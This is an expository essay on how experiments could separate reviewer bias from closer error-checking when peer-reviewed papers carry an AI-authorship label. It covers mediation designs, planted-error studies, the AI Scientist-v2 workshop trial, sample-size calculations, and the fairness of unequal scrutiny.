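If only the AI label is randomized, even data from thousands of reviewers can't show how much of the score gap arose because reviewers found more errors. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, worked out the range of effects consistent with such data in the simplest case, where a reviewer either finds an error or misses it, and either accepts the paper or rejects it. That range always includes zero, so without further assumptions researchers can't even tell whether finding more errors raised or lowered the scores.

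One experiment can measure how many extra errors a label leads reviewers to find, and another can measure how much each error lowers the score. Imai and colleagues warn that multiplying the two results can give the wrong effect when people differ. Suppose a label leads half of reviewers to find two more errors, but these reviewers never take points off for errors. The other half take off a full point per error but find no more than usual. The extra errors lower no one's score, but multiplying the averages (one extra error and half a point per error) gives a drop of 0.5.

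### Changing one link at a time

Better experiments also control something that happens after the reviewer sees the label. The table shows the results to expect if only closer checking or only bias lowers the scores.

| Design | If closer checking causes the gap | If the label lowers scores directly |
|---|---|---|
| Use a clean and a faulty version of the same paper | Gap only in the faulty version | Dislike lowers both scores; a higher price per error lowers only the faulty version's |
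| Reveal the label after reviewers mark errors | Score stays the same | Score falls |
| Give everyone the same reading time | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Give everyone the same list of verified errors | Gap disappears | Gap stays |
| Tell a random half to check closely | Gap shrinks among those told to check | Dislike leaves the gap about the same |

The clean version is difficult to make, because nobody can guarantee that a research paper has no errors. Several experts could audit it first, but a suspicious reviewer may still find something they missed. Reviewers may also complain about passages that are fine, which would lower the clean paper's score even if it had no real errors. If the score gap appears only in the faulty version, reviewers could be finding more errors or deducting more for each one, so the experimenters still have to count the errors reviewers find.

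Telling reviewers that an AI wrote a paper after they have scored it changes their belief about the author but not the errors they have already found. Suppose reviewers give an unlabelled paper 6.4, then lower this to 6.1 when they learn that an AI wrote it. Another group, who saw the label from the start, give it 5.6. The first group's drop of 0.3 points estimates the direct path (bias), which leaves 0.5 points of the 0.8-point gap for the scrutiny path (closer checking). This resembles what Imai and colleagues call a crossover design, and it works only if the first score doesn't affect the second. Reviewers who are reluctant to change a score will make the direct path look too small. A late label can also make reviewers suspicious, because they may wonder why the editor held it back, or decide that a passage they half remember was wrong.

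ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, tried a late reveal with authors' names. Reviewers saw the names after submitting a review and could then edit it. In the 451 reviews analysed in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023), 7.1% of the overall scores changed. Most of the changes probably had little to do with the names, because reviewers who said they had known the authors all along changed 6 of 110 scores (5.5%), while those who had no idea changed 19 of 254 (7.5%). An experiment with AI labels therefore needs a comparison group that gets an irrelevant late message, such as a note about computing costs. The ITCS reviewers also knew in advance that they would see the names, so some may have waited to make up their minds.

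A fixed reading time only stops reviewers from spending longer on AI-labelled work. If the score gap remains, it may still come from better searching, like that of the trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial, rather than from bias.

A more direct method is to give reviewers a list of verified errors. Imai and colleagues propose a *parallel design*, in which half of the participants take part in an ordinary experiment and the researchers set the mediator for the other half. Here, the first half would review the paper normally, with or without an AI label. The second half would review the same paper, also with or without the label, but would be given the list of errors to use when scoring. If the label lowers scores by 0.8 points in the first half and 0.3 in the second, closer scrutiny accounts for the other 0.5.

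This subtraction depends on two added assumptions:

- **Consistency:** an error on the list must affect the score just as much as one the reviewer found alone. This is doubtful, since people may care more about their own discoveries, or take a list from the editor as a hint to reject.
- **No interaction:** each reviewer must charge the same price for an error with and without the label.

Experimenters can partly test the second assumption by randomly assigning error lists of different lengths. If each extra error lowers the score by 0.5 points without a label and 0.8 with one, the assumption is false. Equal average drops wouldn't prove it true, though. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the assumption holds on average but not for any individual, and the parallel design estimates an effect of 0 when the true effect is 1.

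Consistency is easier to defend when people don't notice the manipulation. In a brain-stimulation experiment that Imai and colleagues discuss, every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was on. A reviewer will almost certainly notice a list of errors, but may pay little attention to an instruction to open five references. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes a six-group design for this kind of mild encouragement. Participants either get the treatment or don't, and within each condition the researchers encourage them towards more of the mediator, towards less, or not at all.

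Assigning the instruction at random also solves the problem of stern reviewers, who find more errors and give lower scores anyway, because they should be equally common among those who get the instruction and those who don't. If the instruction leads reviewers to find one more error on average and lowers the average score by 0.4 points, the estimated effect of finding an error is a drop of 0.4 points. This estimate applies only to reviewers who respond to the instruction, and it is wrong if the instruction lowers scores in some other way. For example, "Check this paper closely" could sound like a warning that something is wrong with the paper, so a routine request to open five references would be safer.

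### What has worked in real peer review

Several of these components have already worked in real venues. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published studies that intervened in working journals, conferences and funding agencies.

Planting errors is practical, and journals can get some consent from reviewers first. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* warned its reviewers that it would assess them at some point and let them opt out. Two months later, it sent 262 of them an invented migraine trial containing 23 errors, and 203 returned reviews. In the 1998 *BMJ* experiment on hiding authors' names, four groups knew they were in a study and a fifth did not. All five groups found about two of the eight planted errors, so knowing about the study doesn't seem to have made reviewers much more careful.

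Boudreau points out that the number of planted errors a reviewer finds reflects only a small part of the review. At the *BMJ*, hiding the authors' names hardly changed that number but roughly halved the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection. Boudreau suggests that the journal could have varied the number of errors in the migraine trial, or sent some reviewers a version with none.

A 1977 experiment by Mahoney suggests, like the fake antibiotics trial, that reviewers check a paper more closely when they are less inclined to believe it. Mahoney sent behavioural scientists versions of a paper with the same methods but different results, and every version contained the same kind of internal contradiction. About 71% of reviewers noticed it when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, compared with 31% when the results supported it. But only 67 reviewers took part, spread over five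 versions, and Boudreau warns that chance differences between the groups could explain the result.

Errors can also be too hard to find. If almost nobody finds an error with or without a label, the experiment can't show whether the label helps. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, a set of event slides by Khuong, Guyon and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which Shah's team submitted three variants of a paper to a leading AI conference, each with one major error in a key contribution. The submissions received 79 reviews. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), 54 reviewers made no comment on the part with the most blatant error, 19 thought it was sound and one called it fishy.

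Instructions have worked less well. The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* randomly gave some reviewers a checklist and added a statistical reviewer to some papers. On a 36-item quality scale, papers improved by 4.5 points with ordinary review, 4.7 with the checklist and 9.1 with the statistician. Khuong and colleagues report that 27% of ICLR 2025 reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them, but acceptance rates did not change significantly. A polite request to check closely may therefore change too little to be useful, and a concrete task, such as recalculating a table, is more likely to work.

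Reviewers can sometimes work out information that has been hidden from them. At the *American Economic Review*, reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names guessed them correctly in about 46% of cases. Some reviewers will also recognise AI writing without a label, which makes the labelled and unlabelled groups more alike and the label's effect look smaller.

### The AI Scientist-v2 trial

The best-known test of AI-written papers in live peer review used no labels. The AI Scientist-v2 is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that devises experiments, runs them and writes up the results. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), a workshop at ICLR.

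*The AI Scientist-v2* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) is inconsistent about what the workshop's reviewers knew. It states in one place that they learned of the experiment only after peer review, and in another that they knew beforehand that some submissions could be AI-generated. The second account is correct. The workshop's instructions, ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* (2025), told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, that getting one was "possible, though unlikely", and that anyone who objected could email the organisers to avoid them. Reviewers did not learn which three papers were AI-generated.

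One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough to beat the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two received 3, 4 and 7, and 3, 3 and 3. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that the team withdrew the best paper as planned, and that the organisers would very likely have accepted it otherwise. However, Sakana AI notes in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers never gave the paper its final review, which could have led to a rejection.

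A warning about the whole pool should add much less checking time per paper than a label on one paper. A reviewer who has only the warning should think there is about a 7% chance that any given paper is AI-generated, compared with close to 100% for a labelled paper. Suppose the reviewer expects a serious error in 20% of human papers and 40% of AI papers. The warning raises the expected risk for each paper from 20% to 21.4%, which adds little more than a minute to the best checking time. A label raises it to 40% and adds about 14 minutes.

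The warning also covered all 43 papers, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. If it made reviewers a little more suspicious, they may have scored every paper lower. The opt-out could have raised the AI papers' scores by removing the reviewers who most disliked AI papers. People had also picked the best papers to submit. They pursued three of about 40 AI-generated ideas and chose among several finished manuscripts for each. The scores therefore can't show how reviewers treat typical AI papers, with or without a label.

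The successful paper in the trial contained real errors that a more suspicious reviewer could have found. Yamada and colleagues inspected its code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. They also found a caption that misinterpreted a graph and a claim that one of the paper's figures contradicted. They mention none of these faults in their summary of the workshop reviews. The reviewers mainly asked for a clearer rationale and more experiments.

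The workshop could have sent each AI paper, with a definite label, to three more reviewers. But with nine reviews in each group and scores that typically vary by 1.5 points, it would have had a good chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about two points or more.

### A full experiment on research papers

A larger experiment could combine the designs that have worked. It would use four short machine-learning papers that an AI system really did research and write, so the label would be true and the other reviewers would simply not see it. Experts would audit each paper, correct the errors they find, and then make a second version with eight planted errors:

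- two invented references
- two real references that don't support the claims citing them
- two numbers that contradict a table
- one conclusion that contradicts a figure
- one overlap between training and test data, visible only in the code

*FLAWS* by Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, could supply some of the material. Each paper would also have 16 control passages that the auditors have confirmed are sound, including a few that look odd, so that the experimenters can calculate a false alarm rate.

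Each reviewer would go through five steps:

1. Review a different, unlabelled paper, which shows how stern they usually are.
2. Receive one of the four papers, with or without planted errors and with or without an AI label, all at random. Reviewers without the label see a statement of the same length about computing costs.
3. Read for ten minutes. A random half then give a provisional score out of 10.
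4. Check the paper for as long as they like on a website that opens references and runs the code, and that logs both.
5. Mark every fault, give a final score and guess who wrote the paper.

Judges who can't see the label would then decide which of the other complaints are valid. The results might look like this:

| | No label | AI label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, clean version | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
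| Final score, faulty version | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Planted errors found | 2.4 | 3.6 | |

Without a label, reviewers find 2.4 errors and score the flawed version 1.2 points below the clean one, or 0.5 points per error. With the label, they find 3.6 errors and score it 1.8 points below, which is also 0.5 per error. The label leads them to find 1.2 more errors, so closer checking accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8-point gap between labelled and unlabelled scores. The remaining 0.2 points appear even in the clean version. If reviewers who saw the label had found only 2.4 errors and given the same scores, they would have deducted 0.75 points per error, and the whole gap would be a direct effect of the label.

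Because the faulty version is assigned at random, stern reviewers don't distort the estimates of how much each reported error lowers the score. The calculation does assume that a planted error lowers the score only if the reviewer reports it. This assumption would fail if an error made a paper vaguely unconvincing, or if a reviewer noticed an error but didn't mark it. The reference and code logs help identify errors that were noticed but not marked, because a reviewer who opened an invented reference and found nothing probably noticed the problem.

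The sample has to be large because the key result is a difference between two gaps, 0.8 and 0.2. If final scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the experimenters need about 196 reviewers in each of the four groups, or 784 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level. If scores on the first and second papers have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the first paper's scores reduces this to 147 per group, or 588 in total. To get that many, the experimenters would have to invite about 750 people at the 78% response rate of the migraine trial, or about 1,100 at the 53% rate of the 1998 *BMJ* experiment.

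With 147 reviewers per group, the experiment could also detect a difference of about 0.6 planted errors, if error counts vary as much as in the later *BMJ* trial. It would probably miss the 0.2-point penalty on the clean version, because detecting that would take about 660 reviewers per group. If the difference between the gaps were 0.3 points instead of 0.6, the total sample would have to be four times as large. Four papers are too few to represent a field, however many people review them.

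### When real errors make an unfair comparison

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not settle whether the lower score is fair. Suppose two equally good papers have four errors each. Reviewers check the AI-labelled paper more closely, so they find and report three of its errors but only two in the unlabelled paper. If each reported error lowers the score by half a point, the AI-labelled paper scores half a point lower than the other.

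Nobody in this example is prejudiced about the score, and every reported error is real. Asking a judge to check the reported errors wouldn't reveal the unfairness, because the judge would confirm all five. The unfairness arises because reviewers missed two errors in the unlabelled paper but only one in the AI-labelled paper.

A journal could require equal checking. If reviewers found 50% of the errors in both papers, or 75% in both, the gap would disappear. Equal checking is easiest when a computer can run the check on every submission, such as looking up references. It is harder for reading, because a journal can ask reviewers to follow the same steps but can't make them equally suspicious.

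Alternatively, the journal could run a blind audit by sending both papers to a new auditor who doesn't know which one had the label. The auditor has to search both papers from scratch, not just check the errors already reported. If the auditor finds all four errors in each, the editor can see that the papers are equally good. An audit deals with differences in suspicion better than a checklist, but it takes another expert's time, and the auditor may recognise AI writing. Journals could reserve audits for close decisions, or audit a random sample to learn how much more closely their reviewers check labelled work.

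Giving riskier work more checking can find more errors overall, but the gain is small in the checking-time model. Spending about 28 minutes on the AI-labelled paper finds 75% of its errors, and spending about 14 minutes on the other paper finds 50%. Splitting the same 42 minutes equally would find about 65% in each. If both papers have four errors, equal checking finds 5.2 in total and unequal checking finds 5.0, so checking the AI-labelled paper more closely doesn't help. If the AI-labelled paper has eight errors and the other has four, unequal checking finds 8.0 and equal checking finds 7.8. Equal checking would still show the difference in quality, since the AI-labelled paper would score about 1.3 points lower.

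The reply is stronger when a single error could do serious harm. If an AI-labelled medical paper gives the wrong dose, the journal should reject or correct it, even if nobody would have checked an unlabelled paper so closely. But when two papers compete for a conference's last place, choosing between them by the number of errors found is fair only if reviewers checked both equally closely. The conference can still check risky papers more closely and ask the authors to fix any errors it finds, as long as it ranks papers on checks that all of them went through.
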